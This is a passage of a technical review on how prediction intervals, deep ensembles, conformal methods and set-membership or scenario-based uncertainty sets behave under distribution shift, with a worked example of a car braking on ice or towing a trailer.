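Without a shift, the four conformal methods covered at least 94.6% of outcomes on every dataset. Under hard shift, the 11 methods that always return an interval had average coverage between 40% and 75%. Soft shift lowered coverage less on average, but for most methods coverage in the worst subgroup was a further 5 to 10 percentage points lower. On three of the datasets, the subgroups were ranges of the shifting variable, so the worst one tended to be furthest from the old data.

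The kind of hard shift affected coverage more than the choice of method did. The 11 methods averaged 46% coverage on the five extrapolation datasets and 81% on the other two. Lawal and colleagues found no detectable difference between the methods' rankings by interval score, though a test on seven datasets has little power. Coverage tended to fall more where the prediction error grew more, with a rank correlation of 0.74. The typical error grew 1.4-fold on the power plant dataset and 70-fold on the yacht dataset.

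The winter sensor dataset is the only one recorded in the field over time, so it is the closest to the case of a machine entering a new season. In one run, the Gaussian process's intervals covered between 69% and 74% of outcomes in each month from December to March, and those of the conformal quantile trees covered between 86% and 93%. On held-out hours from before December, all the methods plotted covered between 93% and 97%. Coverage fell when the season changed and stayed lower through March, and tests on the earlier months showed no sign of the drop.

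### Why the intervals fail

A tree model splits the range of each input into segments and predicts a constant within each. Beyond the last split, both the prediction and its interval stay constant even when the outcome changes. In the building data, the quantile forest and the conformal quantile trees predicted an average heating load of 22.8 kWh/m² at 40% glazing, the value they had learned at 25%, but the actual average was 25.4. The intervals from all the tree methods that always give a prediction covered only 2–4% of these buildings and none of the fast yachts. Conformal calibration couldn't correct this, because it widens an interval by an amount learned on data where the predictions were accurate.

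By contrast, a Gaussian process's uncertainty estimate grows with distance from the training data, so it often covers outcomes far away, but only with very wide intervals. Their width depends largely on the kernel, a function the engineer chooses to set how fast the correlation between points decays with distance. With one common kernel, the intervals covered every outcome in the ship data but were twice as wide as the outcome's entire range, too wide for a planner to use. The method also relies on new inputs looking different from the training data. In the winter sensor data they looked similar, and the two Gaussian-process methods had the lowest coverage of all, at 71–72%.

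The ensemble of five networks ranked its errors better than it estimated their size. Under hard shift, the rank correlation between interval width and error had a median of 0.65 across datasets, so wider intervals tended to go with larger errors. Coverage was still only 60%, because the networks disagreed too little. Multiplying the widths by a suitable factor could restore coverage. Lawal and colleagues did not test whether a factor fitted on old data would be large enough on new data, and the frozen calibration of the tree models gives reason to doubt that it would.

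A car's controller can still use an ensemble that ranks errors well to judge which of two manoeuvres is riskier, even when the ensemble's intervals are too narrow to keep the gap above 2 m. The constant-width intervals of split conformal prediction do not provide this information.

### Abstention

Weighted conformal prediction was the only method that stayed near 95% on most datasets, and it did so by often returning an infinite interval. It gives more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new inputs, and the interval becomes infinite when too few of them do. This happened on 85% of cases under hard shift, and on 98% of those that required extrapolation. A car that received an infinite interval would need its fallback controller. That is a sensible response where the old data contain no information about the new situation, but a machine that spends 98% of its time in fallback would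 rarely perform its intended task.

The method abstained mostly because it had too few relevant calibration cases. Under soft shift, Lawal and colleagues could calculate the exact weights on six datasets. The method abstained on 28% of cases with exact weights and on 26% with estimated ones, so better weight estimates would not have reduced abstention.

An answer doesn't guarantee safety either. On the concrete data, the method answered only 3% of cases, about eight per run, and covered 67% of them. With the new engine fault and the winter sensor, the inputs were similar enough to earlier data for it to answer 63% and 32% of cases, respectively. It covered 97% and 95% of those, but the theory doesn't guarantee this, because weights based on inputs can't correct for a change in how the outcome depends on those inputs. Ice causes this kind of change if the car has no road thermometer.

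### Why testing on old data doesn't help

Engineers usually choose a model's settings by testing candidates on held-out data. Lawal and colleagues did this for every method, using only old data, and then checked whether the gains carried over to new data. The tuned version had a better interval score than the default in 59% of cases without a shift, 58% under soft shift, and 49% under hard shift. Under hard shift, the correlation between the gain on old data and the gain on new data was 0.04.

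This average was nearly zero, but it included large changes in both directions. Old data favoured a different kernel for the conformal Gaussian process. Switching to that kernel cut the process's coverage on the ship data from 100% to 54% and raised it on the building data from 25% to 72%. Kernels that fit the available data equally well can behave quite differently away from those data.

Splitting the data carelessly can make calibration fail even without a regime change. The engine data contain many measurements from each engine. When calibration measurements came from engines that the model had also trained on, the conformal methods' coverage of new engines dropped by as much as 6 percentage points, and by as much as 12 in the band of remaining life with the poorest coverage. The intervals were also 10–30% narrower, which made them look better. A car manufacturer has the same problem if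 it calibrates on the vehicles, drivers or roads that supplied the training data.

Three of the datasets are simulations and one comes from towing-tank tests, the training sets had at most 3,000 rows, and no controller acted on the predictions. The exact percentages depend on these details, but the collapse under extrapolation doesn't depend much on them, because it comes from how the models extend beyond their data.

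### When the width itself adapts wrongly

After a regime change, an interval whose width varies with the situation can perform worse than one that keeps its old width. In *Do Machine Learning Ensembles Beat Published Quotas?*, Mai and Kang (2026) predicted how many first-year students each degree programme in Vietnam would enrol. Their 90% intervals used a volatility model, which predicts the size of the error from features such as the programme's size and how far last year's intake was from its quota. They divided each past error by its predicted size, took the 90% quantile of these ratios, and multiplied it by the predicted error size for each new programme.

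The intervals covered 89.3% of outcomes in 2024. In 2025 the country introduced a new school-leaving exam and merged its separate admission rounds into one. The same kind of interval, calibrated on 2024, then covered 74.6% of outcomes. The mean error rose from 11.3 to 18.5 students, yet the average width of the intervals shrank from 65.6 to 51.2.

The narrowing came from an unusually calm 2024, when the share of programmes that exactly filled their quotas rose from 39% to 63%. The volatility model bases its predicted error size on the previous year's deviations. These were small, so the predicted error size fell by 19%. The share of exactly filled programmes then dropped to about 10%. The car from the previous section whose intervals widen with speed has the same defect. Drivers slow down on ice, so the intervals narrow just as the errors grow.

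Constant-width intervals had higher overall coverage than adaptive ones, at 83.3%, but they covered 92% of outcomes for the smallest fifth of programmes and only 65.8% for the largest fifth. Adaptive intervals covered 76.4% of outcomes for the largest fifth, so adapting the width still helped where errors were biggest.

Coverage in 2025 was even lower, at 71.7%, when Mai and Kang repeated the analysis with separate universities for training and calibration, so the overlap between the two in the first analysis probably does not explain the drop. Both analyses lacked data from 141 of the 298 universities, which had not yet published their 2025 intake. Private universities were missing more often, and the true national figure could be higher or lower.

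### One shift, eight different losses

The same event can make one estimate unreliable and leave another unaffected. Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, studied eight tasks from one supply-chain dataset, such as predicting the payment terms or the sales office for an order. Because each outcome is a category, the conformal method returns a set of categories meant to contain the right one 90% of the time. For each task, Lee trained 50 boosted-tree models, differing only in their random seed, on data from before February 2020. Lee then calibrated them on data from the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic and tested them on data from after July 2020.

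Coverage for payment terms fell from 90.8% to 13.7%. Two other tasks also lost more than 70 points, four lost between 8.5 and 18.5 points, and coverage for the sales office stayed at 99.9%. In a comparison that used only data from 2018 and 2019, no task lost more than 2 points, which supports the view that the pandemic, rather than the passage of time, caused the losses.

Standard tests for input changes raised an alarm on all eight tasks, but the strength of their signals was almost unrelated to the loss. This fits the total-variation limit, which depends on changes in the score distribution. A large change in an input that a model hardly uses may leave its scores unchanged.

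Lee therefore proposed a warning sign that engineers can calculate before deployment. It is the share of a model's total feature importance that belongs to its most important input, and a share above 40% marks the model as vulnerable. This is plausible because a model that relies heavily on one input has little other information to use when that input moves outside the range seen in training. Across the eight tasks, the rank correlation between this share and the lost coverage was 0.83.

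The threshold does less well on data that Lee did not use to choose it. Lee chose 40% because it fell in a gap between the shares for the eight tasks, and even among those tasks it raised a false alarm for the sales office, whose share was 42.6%. On eight datasets from other fields, two models lost more than 15 points of coverage. The rule flagged one, a forest-cover model that lost 82 points, but missed the other, whose share was 21%. It raised no false alarms on these datasets, but four of the eight had no real shift, so their stable coverage is weak evidence for the rule.

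Tasks with more categories also lost more coverage, and with only eight tasks Lee could not separate the effect of the number of categories from that of the importance share. Across the eight supply-chain tasks and the eight other datasets together, the importance share remained a strong predictor after allowing for the number of categories, and adding the number of categories did not improve the prediction.

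The rule largely fails for other types of model. With neural networks, six of the same eight tasks had a share below 40%, and five of those six lost between 24 and 78 points. For random forests, the correlation was only 0.30. Switching to another implementation of boosted trees cut the loss on one task from 72 points to 1 and raised it on another from 19 to 62. Lee therefore limits the rule to boosted trees and calls the threshold exploratory. A low share is no reassurance for the many controllers that rely on neural networks.

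A model's own confidence was no better a guide. In the three tasks with the worst losses, the predicted probabilities became more concentrated on a few categories after the shift, as though the cases had become easier. In the other four tasks Lee measured, the probabilities spread out, as one would hope with unfamiliar data. A monitor that checked only for rising uncertainty would therefore have detected the milder failures and missed the three severe ones.

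## How far disagreement within an ensemble measures error

In the engineering benchmark, the ensemble of five networks gave wider intervals where its errors were larger, but under hard shift those intervals covered only 60% of outcomes. Both results follow from how the ensemble's members differ and what they share.

### Building a deep ensemble

A deep ensemble is a group of neural networks that an engineer trains separately for the same task. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, recommend five networks by default. For each input, a network outputs a mean μ and a variance σ², and training minimises

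(log σ²)/2 + (y − μ)²/(2σ²)

over the training outcomes y. A large error costs less if the stated variance is also large, but the logarithm penalises large variances everywhere else. Each network starts from its own random weights and receives the data in its own random order. All of them train on the full dataset. Giving each network a random resample of the data made the results worse, probably because a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct cases.

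Random starting weights are enough to make ensemble members disagree because training can end at many different solutions. In *Deep Ensembles*, Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) compared image classifiers trained from different starts. The classifiers had similar accuracy, but their weights were nearly orthogonal and they disagreed on many images. Snapshots from a single training run agreed far more often, as did perturbed copies of one trained network. An engineer who wants this much disagreement therefore needs several full training runs.

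### Splitting the variance

For M members with means μₘ and variances σₘ², and with μ* as the average of the means, the variance of the combined prediction is

σ*² = (1/M) Σ σₘ² + (1/M) Σ (μₘ − μ*)².

The average of the members' own variances represents noise in the outcome, which would remain even with a perfect model. The variance between the members' means measures their disagreement.

Suppose five networks predict how many metres the gap to the car ahead will shrink in the next second while the car brakes. Their means are 1.00, 1.10, 0.90, 1.05 and 0.95, and each predicts a variance of 0.04, which matches the dry-road standard deviation of 0.2 m. The means average 1.00 and their squared deviations add up to 0.025, so the variance between members is 0.005. Adding this to the predicted variance of 0.04 gives a total variance of 0.045, or a standard deviation of 0.21 m.

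Now the car tows a heavy trailer, which none of the training drives included. Its deceleration is 1.6 metres per second squared lower, so the gap shrinks by an extra 0.8 m over one second. The total loss of gap is 1.8 m, nearly four standard deviations from the prediction. A Gaussian with this standard deviation gives an error that large about once in 6,000 steps. The members still agree because they all learned how the car brakes without a trailer.

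### Shared bias

An error that all members share does not appear in the variance between them. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, show this with a deep ensemble trained on a curve that oscillates quickly in one region, where the data contain almost no noise. The networks all smoothed over the oscillations in the same way, so their predictions there were wrong but differed little. They also overestimated the noise variance there because training had treated the systematic error as noise.

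That inflated noise term can keep the total variance roughly right, though for the wrong reason, as long as conditions stay as they were in training. It does not account for a bias that appears later. The trailer's 0.8 m bias was not in the training errors, so no network could have learned to include it in its variance.

Adding members to an ensemble doesn't remove a bias that they all share. *Amplitude Uncertainties Everywhere All at Once* (2025) reports such a bias in networks that approximate the probabilities of particle collisions. The bias persisted in an ensemble because it came from the limited flexibility of the network design, which was the same for every member. Jiménez and colleagues add that many methods for estimating uncertainty capture only the randomness of training and leave out the uncertainty that comes from having collected one dataset rather than another.

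### Checks for ensembles

Weather forecasters have used ensembles for decades, and most of the checks come from them. A rank histogram counts how many members lie below each outcome. With five members there are six possible ranks, and each should occur a sixth of the time if the ensemble is calibrated, so the outcome should lie outside the members' range in a third of cases.

Weather ensembles consist of simulated outcomes, whereas a deep ensemble consists of predicted means, which leave out the noise in outcomes. In the braking example, even if the outcome follows a Gaussian with mean 1.00 m and standard deviation 0.2 m, it lies outside the range from 0.90 to 1.10 m in 62% of cases, so the histogram would wrongly suggest a serious fault. To use the histogram, the engineer has to draw one random outcome from each member's distribution and rank the real outcome among those draws.

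The ratio of spread to error compares the predicted standard deviation with the root-mean-square error of the ensemble mean. It should be close to 1. If the stated standard deviation stays at 0.2 m on ice, where the errors have one of 0.4 m, the ratio is 0.5. Small ensembles need a correction, which Dirkson and Buehner (2025), in *Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?*, give for n members as

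expected squared error = ((n + 1)/n) × expected ensemble variance.

The factor allows for chance error in an average of only n members. Without it, a perfect ensemble of five would have a ratio of 0.91 and look slightly overconfident.

An ensemble can pass both checks and still be unreliable. Dirkson and Buehner simulated 100,000 forecasts with 50 members each. In one simulation the members varied too little over time, with a variance of 0.6 where the true value was 1. The ensemble passed both checks, since the histogram was flat and the spread matched the error. But when the forecast was far from the long-run average, the outcome tended to lie among the most extreme members, so the ensemble gave extreme events too low a probability. A car relying on such an ensemble would underestimate the chance that the car ahead brakes hard. Adjusting the spread until the checks pass can make such forecasts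 worse. Dirkson and Buehner recommend comparing the members' long-run mean and variance with those of the outcomes, and checking whether members correlate with each other as strongly as they do with the outcome.

### Ordering cases and sizing errors

The rank correlation between spread and error measures whether errors tend to be larger where the spread is larger. It does not depend on the scale of the spread, so if an engineer halves every standard deviation, the correlation stays the same even though the intervals are now far too narrow.

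Even a perfect uncertainty estimate has a modest rank correlation with the absolute error, because an error can be small by luck in a risky situation. If the car spends half its time on ice and its estimated standard deviation is always correct, at 0.4 m on ice and 0.2 m elsewhere, the correlation is only about 0.35. If the true risk never varies, the correlation is zero. The benchmark's median of 0.65 is therefore high, and reflects errors that differed greatly in size from case to case.

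*Xaurora* (2026), which presents a weather-forecasting model, checks both the ordering and the size of the ensemble's spread. It groups forecasts by their relative spread and plots each group's root-mean-square error against its spread. For a reliable ensemble, the curve follows the diagonal. Multiplying all spreads by one factor moves the curve sideways without changing its slope, so scaling can correct the overall size of the spread but can't make it larger in the situations where error is larger.

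### Tests under shift

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) established the reputation of deep ensembles by comparing methods on increasingly corrupted image, text and advertising data. Its main measure for images was the expected calibration error, the average gap between a classifier's stated confidence and its share of correct answers. For a single network, this error exceeded 0.288 on a quarter of the corrupted versions of the image set CIFAR-10. The corresponding figure for an ensemble of ten was 0.110. Ensembles did best on most measures, and five members gave most of the benefit, but calibration worsened for every method as the corruption increased.

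Researchers later looked for ensembles that use fewer resources. BatchEnsemble stores one shared set of weights and gives each member only a few vectors that rescale them. Blørstad, Mostein and colleagues (2026) compared it with a deep ensemble in *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble*, using ten members in each. To create a shift, they moved the cases with the highest and lowest 2.5% of values on two influential features from the training data to the test set, where they made up about half of the cases. The table shows the results for Californian house prices, scaled to run from 0 to 1. The last column is the square root of the average total variance divided by the root-mean-square error.

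| Model | Variance between members, no shift | Variance between members, shift | Error, shift | Spread/error, shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0.001 | 0.386 | 0.18 | 3.6 |
| BatchEnsemble | 0.001 | 0.073 | 0.18 | 1.9 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.013 | 0.176 | 0.54 | 0.9 |
| Single network | 0 | 0 | 0.54 | 0.4 |

After the shift, both ensembles had the same error, which had less than doubled from about 0.097. The variance between members rose far more, 73-fold in BatchEnsemble and 386-fold in the deep ensemble. Disagreement correctly indicated that the new cases were harder, but its size was a poor guide to the size of the error. Here it was far too large, and a car that used it to set safety margins would be safe but might hardly move.

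The ensembles' uncertainty estimates also helped rank cases by error. When Blørstad and colleagues kept only the predictions with the lowest estimated uncertainty, the error fell, both with and without the shift. On a smaller diabetes dataset, removing the extreme cases from training barely changed either the error or the disagreement.

The single network had the best coverage on the shifted house prices, although its spread was only 0.4 times its root-mean-square error. A few very large errors would explain this, since they raise the root-mean-square error but hardly affect coverage. For a controller, those errors may be the ones that cause a collision, so checking both measures is worthwhile.

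Results for BatchEnsemble on images are much less favourable. Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026), in *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, tested it on the most heavily corrupted CIFAR-10 images. Its expected calibration error was 0.308, close to the 0.323 of a single network, while a deep ensemble had 0.206. On a measure of disagreement between members, BatchEnsemble scored 0.008 and the deep ensemble 0.176. Blørstad and colleagues suspect that the way image networks reuse weights keeps the members alike, but they concede that this doesn't explain why Zamyatin and colleagues found the same problem in a simple network that doesn't reuse weights in this way. An engineer who wants to use BatchEnsemble to save computing resources should measure how much its members disagree on the intended task.

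Sharing most of a network also limited how much ensembling helped when Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested it on satellite images in *Beyond Accuracy*. They kept the weights of large pretrained image models fixed and trained five small classifiers on each model's output. They then added synthetic clouds to the test images. At the middle of five severity levels, accuracy fell from 84% to 34% on average. For the 15 models with an ensemble, ensembling reduced the average expected calibration error from 0.33 to about 0.30. At the highest severity, it made calibration worse for six of the 15.

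The five classifiers all received the same features, so any distortion that clouds caused in those features misled all of them. This makes the experiment a weak test of fully independent networks, but a realistic one for robots that run several small predictors on one shared vision model. Without ensembling, abstaining on the 10% of predictions with the lowest confidence raised accuracy on clean images, but the gain shrank to zero as the clouds thickened.

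### Why a clearer signal can be less useful

In *Disagreeing for All the Wrong Reasons* (November 2026), Bernardino and Aparicio studied whether disagreement identifies a classifier's errors. Their motivating case is a newsroom that uses several detectors for fake videos and has time to review only a tenth of the results. They used theory and simulation, not trained detectors. They compared disagreement with the entropy of the average prediction, which is highest when the averaged probability is near 50%. This entropy already includes disagreement, because it equals the members' average entropy plus their disagreement.

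In simulations of 40 settings, with ensembles of 3 to 50 members and 200 studies per setting, reviewing the 10% of cases with the most disagreement caught fewer errors in every setting than reviewing the 10% with the highest entropy. The gap ranged from 13 to 65 percentage points. Members can differ widely in confidence while all choosing the correct label, and such cases take up reviews that could have caught real errors.

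In the theoretical model, some cases belong to a shifted regime in which the members scatter more. For a given average prediction, measured as a log-odds value, knowing the regime changes the probability of an error by at most

0.23 (τ₁² − τ₀²)/(M s²),

where τ₀ and τ₁ are the standard deviations of the members' individual noise in the ordinary and shifted regimes, and s is that of an ambiguity they all share. With s = 0.5, τ₀ = 0.3 and τ₁ = 0.9, the limit is 22 percentage points for three members and about 2 for thirty. More members make the regime easier to recognise, but averaging over them also removes the individual noise that distinguished it. The errors that remain come mostly from the shared ambiguity, on which disagreement has no bearing.

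The proof covers classifiers that average log-odds, but the simulated classifiers averaged probabilities, and real detectors may differ from both. The result still gives a controller reason to rank situations by total uncertainty unless a test shows that disagreement alone does better.

### Two ways to calibrate an ensemble

Split conformal prediction can turn the ensemble's spread into an interval. Each past case's score is its error divided by its spread. If q is the 90th smallest of 99 scores, the interval for a new case is the ensemble mean plus or minus q times the spread for that case.

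The choice of spread matters once conditions change. If the five braking predictions are typical of dry-road driving, q is about 1.55 for the total standard deviation of 0.21 m and about 4.7 for the 0.07 m between members, so both give an interval of ±0.33 m. If the disagreement then doubles, the interval based on total spread grows only to ±0.38 m, while the one based on disagreement alone grows to ±0.66 m. The wider interval is the right width for ice, where the errors double, but disagreement won't necessarily double with them. With the trailer, disagreement doesn't grow at all, and both intervals miss the outcome by almost half a metre.

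The other method uses only the spreads, not the past errors, so it gives an alarm threshold but no interval for the outcome. The engineer sorts the 99 past spreads and takes the 90th smallest as the threshold, say 0.12 m between members. If conditions don't change, a new spread exceeds it at most 10% of the time, ignoring ties. A spread of 0.11 m raises no alarm, whether the error turns out to be 0.1 m or 0.8 m.

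An alarm based on ensemble spread can sound before any large error has occurred, and the robot controller SODA-MPC uses one to switch to its fallback. At one prediction per second, though, a 90% threshold can produce six false alarms a minute. A 99.9% threshold reduces this to about one every 17 minutes, but it needs at least 999 past spreads and misses more real changes. The trailer would not set off the alarm at either threshold, because the members' spread is still 0.07 m.

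## Uncertainty sets that a single observation can refute

An engineer can set an alarm threshold on an ensemble's spread to give false alarms at a chosen rate, but an uncertainty set with a hard bound permits no misses, so a single outcome outside it refutes it. If an engineer assumes a prediction is never wrong by more than 1 m, one error of 1.1 m shows the assumption is false. A long run without such an error only weakly supports the assumption, because a bound that fails once in 100 steps on average still has a 5% chance of holding for 299 steps in a row.

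The car's errors are Gaussian and have no maximum, so any hard bound on them is false, and the engineer can only choose how rarely errors exceed it. On average, an error exceeds 0.6 m about once every six minutes on the dry road and once every seven or eight seconds on ice. An error exceeds 1 m once every 20 days of continuous driving on the dry road and once every 80 seconds on ice. The 1 m bound therefore almost never raises a false alarm, but the car may drive on ice for over a minute before an error refutes the bound.

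### Set-membership estimation

Set-membership estimation uses a noise bound to narrow down an unknown parameter. *Active exploration in adaptive model predictive control* (2020) describes it as a technique for systems with bounded noise whose statistical properties are unknown. The engineer first chooses a prior set Θ₀ that is sure to contain the parameter θ. After each step, the estimator finds the set Δₖ of all parameter values that could have produced the latest observation with noise inside the bound. It keeps only those that also belonged to the previous set:

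Θₖ = Θₖ₋₁ ∩ Δₖ.

The set can only shrink. *Robust MPC with recursive model update* (Lorenzen, Cannon and Allgöwer, 2019) proves that the set always contains the true θ if θ is constant, the prior set contains θ, and the noise stays within its bound.

Suppose the next state of a system is θx + w, where x is the current state, the noise w lies between −0.1 and 0.1, and the prior set for θ runs from 0.5 to 1.5. The first two rows of the table show how two observations narrow this set. Then θ jumps to 1.1, and the last two rows show two possible next observations.

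| θ | Current state | Next state | Values of θ that fit | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the jump | 1 | 0.85 | 0.75 to 0.95 | 0.75 to 0.95 |
| Before the jump | 2 | 1.55 | 0.725 to 0.825 | 0.75 to 0.825 |
| After the jump | 1 | 1.05 | 0.95 to 1.15 | nothing |
| After the jump | 0.2 | 0.22 | 0.6 to 1.6 | 0.75 to 0.825 |

From x = 1, the observation empties the set and reveals the change. From x = 0.2, the old set allows any next state between 0.05 and 0.265, so observing 0.22 is consistent with it. In general, one observation confines θ to an interval of width 0.2/x, so it narrows θ less when x is small. This jump is certain to be detected in one step only if x is above 0.73. If the noise is uniform, a step from x = 0.2 reveals the jump 27.5% of the time, and a system resting at x = 0 never reveals it.

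A smaller change in θ can do more harm. If θ had moved only to 0.9, a next state of 0.9 from x = 1 would fit values from 0.8 to 1.0, and the set would shrink to between 0.8 and 0.825. It would then look more precise but exclude the true value. The controller has to respect its limits for every θ in the set, so a smaller set makes it less conservative, which *Robust MPC for Uncertain Linear Systems* (2025) counts as a gain. In this case, the controller would reduce its margin when the estimate had become wrong.

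An empty set doesn't show which assumption failed. The parameter may have changed, but a single disturbance of 0.2 or a faulty sensor reading can also empty the set. An engineer can avoid such false alarms by assuming a larger noise bound, but the estimate becomes less precise. The convergence proof by Lorenzen and colleagues requires the real noise to reach the edge of the assumed range. If the engineer allows for noise of 0.2 but the real noise never exceeds 0.1, and x stays at 1, the interval for θ will never be narrower than 0.2.

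Convergence also needs persistent excitation, meaning inputs that keep moving the system enough to reveal every parameter. *Robust adaptive model predictive control with persistent excitation conditions* (2022) states that the set then converges to the true value with probability 1. Lorenzen and colleagues simulated a system with three unknown parameters and added a constraint that forced the input to keep varying. The parameter set shrank towards a single point over 500 steps, but the state kept cycling instead of settling. The equivalent in a car would be repeated slight acceleration and braking just to test the road.

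### Repairs and their costs

One repair is to use only the most recent observations. With a window of two, the set in the example is still empty one step after the jump, because the window mixes both regimes, but it recovers a step later. If the state moves from 1 to 1.05 and then to 1.2, the remaining values of θ run from 1.05 to 1.15. The drawback is that the set can widen again in quiet periods. If θ is 0.8 and the system spends two noiseless steps at x = 0.2, every value from 0.5 to 1.3 becomes possible again.

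An uncertainty set updated from a window of recent observations can still depend on older ones. *Robust adaptive NMPC using ellipsoidal tubes* (2026) updates its set from a fixed number of recent observations but intersects the result with the previous set. Old observations therefore continue to constrain the set, and after a jump the true parameter can still lie outside it.

Another repair is to assume a maximum rate of drift. Lorenzen and colleagues widen the set by d in every direction after each update and then cut it back to the prior set:

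Θₖ = widen(Θₖ₋₁ ∩ Δₖ, d) ∩ Θ₀.

A prediction l steps ahead uses a set widened by a further l × d. With d = 0.01, the interval from 0.75 to 0.825 becomes 0.74 to 0.835 after one step. This rate suits tyre wear, but the jump to 1.1 is at least 27 times faster than it allows. Unless an observation contradicts the set first, the set takes 28 steps to grow enough to include 1.1. Covering the jump at once would require d = 0.275, and the widened set would then run from 0.5 to 1.1, which is 60% of the prior range.

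*Adaptive model predictive control for constrained, linear time varying systems* (2017) defends both assumptions behind this method by arguing that physical principles limit the values a parameter can take, and that adaptive control is only practical if the dynamics change more slowly than the system responds to its inputs. The second argument restricts the method to slow change but doesn't show that change will be slow. A frozen bridge, for example, alters a car's dynamics within a second. *Adaptive MPC under Time Varying Uncertainty* (Bujarbaruah, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) also requires a known maximum rate of change, in this case for an offset added to the state.

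Widening also weakens what the designer can prove. When Lorenzen and colleagues simulated parameters that drifted by up to 0.01 per step, the set kept changing position, shape and size instead of shrinking to a point. The limits still held, but the original stability proof no longer applied, and they recommend the method only for slow drift with persistent excitation. *Linear robust adaptive model predictive control* (2019) retains a weaker stability guarantee, in which the permitted deviation also depends on how much the parameters change. *Safe On-Orbit Dislodging of Deployable Structures via Robust Adaptive MPC* (2025) combines a window with widening for a spacecraft that must free a structure on another spacecraft.

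The third repair is to reset the set when it becomes empty, so the controller returns to the prior set and keeps only the newest observation. In the example this gives 0.95 to 1.15, which contains the true value but is nearly three times as wide as the old interval. The controller must suddenly plan with a larger margin, perhaps when the car is already close to its limit.

A reset can also leave the controller without a plan. Lorenzen and colleagues prove that once their optimisation has a solution, it has one at every later step. For constant parameters, the proof depends on each set lying inside the previous one, which keeps the previous plan valid. With drift, the set can widen, but the previous plan was computed with that widening included. After a reset, the new set contains values that the previous plan was not computed for, so the proof no longer applies.

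*Adaptive Tube MPC* (2026) describes the same difficulty with ordinary updates. A new set can make the optimisation infeasible, either because no suitable feedback law exists or because the planning horizon is too short. The controller then either reformulates the problem or applies the previous plan, corrected for the measured state. After a regime change, the previous plan relies on a refuted set, so a fallback designed for the whole prior set is better.

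Even that fallback fails if the new regime lies outside the prior set, for example if θ jumps to 1.6. A very large prior set could include such values, but the method of Lorenzen and colleagues needs a single feedback law that stabilises the system for every value in the set, and for a wide enough range there may be none.

### Sets built from samples

Hard bounds are difficult to justify for disturbances such as wind or other drivers. Calafiore and Campi (2006), in *The Scenario Approach to Robust Control Design*, replace the bound with samples. The designer draws N independent scenarios and, among the decisions that satisfy the constraint in all of them, picks the one that minimizes the objective. Some new scenarios will still violate the constraint, and the theory gives an upper bound on how often. In predictive control, each scenario is a whole disturbance trajectory over the planning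 horizon (*Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control*, 2026).

With one decision variable, the car's margin can be set to the largest of N recorded absolute errors. More than a share ε of new errors will exceed this margin only if all N recorded errors fell below the (1 − ε)-quantile of the error distribution. If the errors are independent, this has probability (1 − ε)ᴺ. For ε = 0.05 and N = 90, the probability is 0.95⁹⁰ ≈ 0.0099, so the designer can be 99% confident that at most 5% of new errors will exceed the margin.

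For d decision variables and a convex problem, the chance that the violation probability V exceeds ε is

Pr(V > ε) ≤ Σ (N choose j) εʲ (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ʲ, summed over j = 0, …, d − 1.

*The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs* (Campi and Garatti, 2008) shows that this limit is exact for problems in which the number of scenarios that determine the solution equals the number of decision variables. A problem with ten decision variables requires about 370 samples for the same 5% and 99%. Calafiore (2016), whose version of the formula has one more term, stresses that the limit holds for any distribution of the uncertainty.

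The guarantee holds only for the distribution that supplied the samples. The largest of 90 dry-road errors is typically about 0.53 m. Fewer than 1% of dry-road errors exceed that, but 18% of errors on ice do. A margin with a 5% violation probability on the dry road has a 33% violation probability on ice. Because the sampled set allows for some misses, a single miss on ice does not refute it as it would a hard bound, so the car has to count misses.

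*On the risk levels of distributionally robust chance constrained problems* (Heinlein, Alamo and Lucia, 2024) compensates for a possible shift by requiring a lower violation level on the sampled distribution. If no event can become more than M times as likely under the new distribution, the designer divides the permitted violation level ε by M. For example, a designer who samples from errors on ice can cover every centred Gaussian with a standard deviation between 0.2 and 0.4 m by setting M = 2. This lowers the level from 5% to 2.5% and raises the number of samples from 90 to 182.

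This fails in the opposite direction. If the samples come from the dry road, very large errors become more likely on ice by an unbounded factor, so no division is enough. Other distance measures do no better when the permitted risk is small. Heinlein and colleagues compared five measures on 25 Gaussians at a permitted risk of 1%. The ratio M allowed a sampled level of 0.49%, while total variation and two other distances allowed none.

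### Gaussian-process bands

A Gaussian process estimates an unknown function f by a mean μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x) for every input x. Safety controllers often turn these into a band, μ(x) ± βσ(x), that should contain the entire function at all times with probability 1 − δ. A valid choice of β is

β = B + (R/√λ) √(ln det(I + K/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ)),

where R limits the size of the noise, λ is the noise variance used in the regression, and K contains the kernel's values for all pairs of measured inputs. B is an upper limit on the function's norm in the reproducing kernel Hilbert space, a space of functions that the kernel defines. Roughly, the norm is large for functions that vary quickly. The engineer has to supply B in advance, so the band is an uncertainty set that rests on an assumed smoothness.

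Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, argue that engineers have no reliable way to find B. They examined SafeOpt, an algorithm that tunes a controller by trying only settings that the band certifies as safe. There are many formulas for the norm, but they need exact function values, give only lower limits, or have no clear connection to what an engineer knows about a machine. Choosing a huge B doesn't help, because it is unclear what counts as huge and the band becomes so wide that SafeOpt finds nothing new to try.

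Published implementations have avoided the problem by setting β to 2, 3 or 4, but this voids the guarantee. In 10,000 simulated runs on one function, Fiedler and colleagues found that SafeOpt with β = 2 tried an unsafe setting in 2,862 runs. With the valid formula and the true norm, no runs were unsafe. When the norm was set too low, at 2.5, 1,338 runs were unsafe, even though δ was 1%.

Their alternative, LoSBO, instead bases safety on an assumed limit E on the noise and an assumed limit L, known as a Lipschitz constant, on how fast the function can change. If a tried setting had measured performance y, a setting at distance r from it is safe when y − E − Lr is at least the safety threshold. With y = 1.0, E = 0.1, L = 2 and a threshold of 0.5, every setting within 0.2 is safe. The guarantee holds with certainty if both limits are right, but Fiedler and colleagues have no proof that LoSBO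 will explore well.

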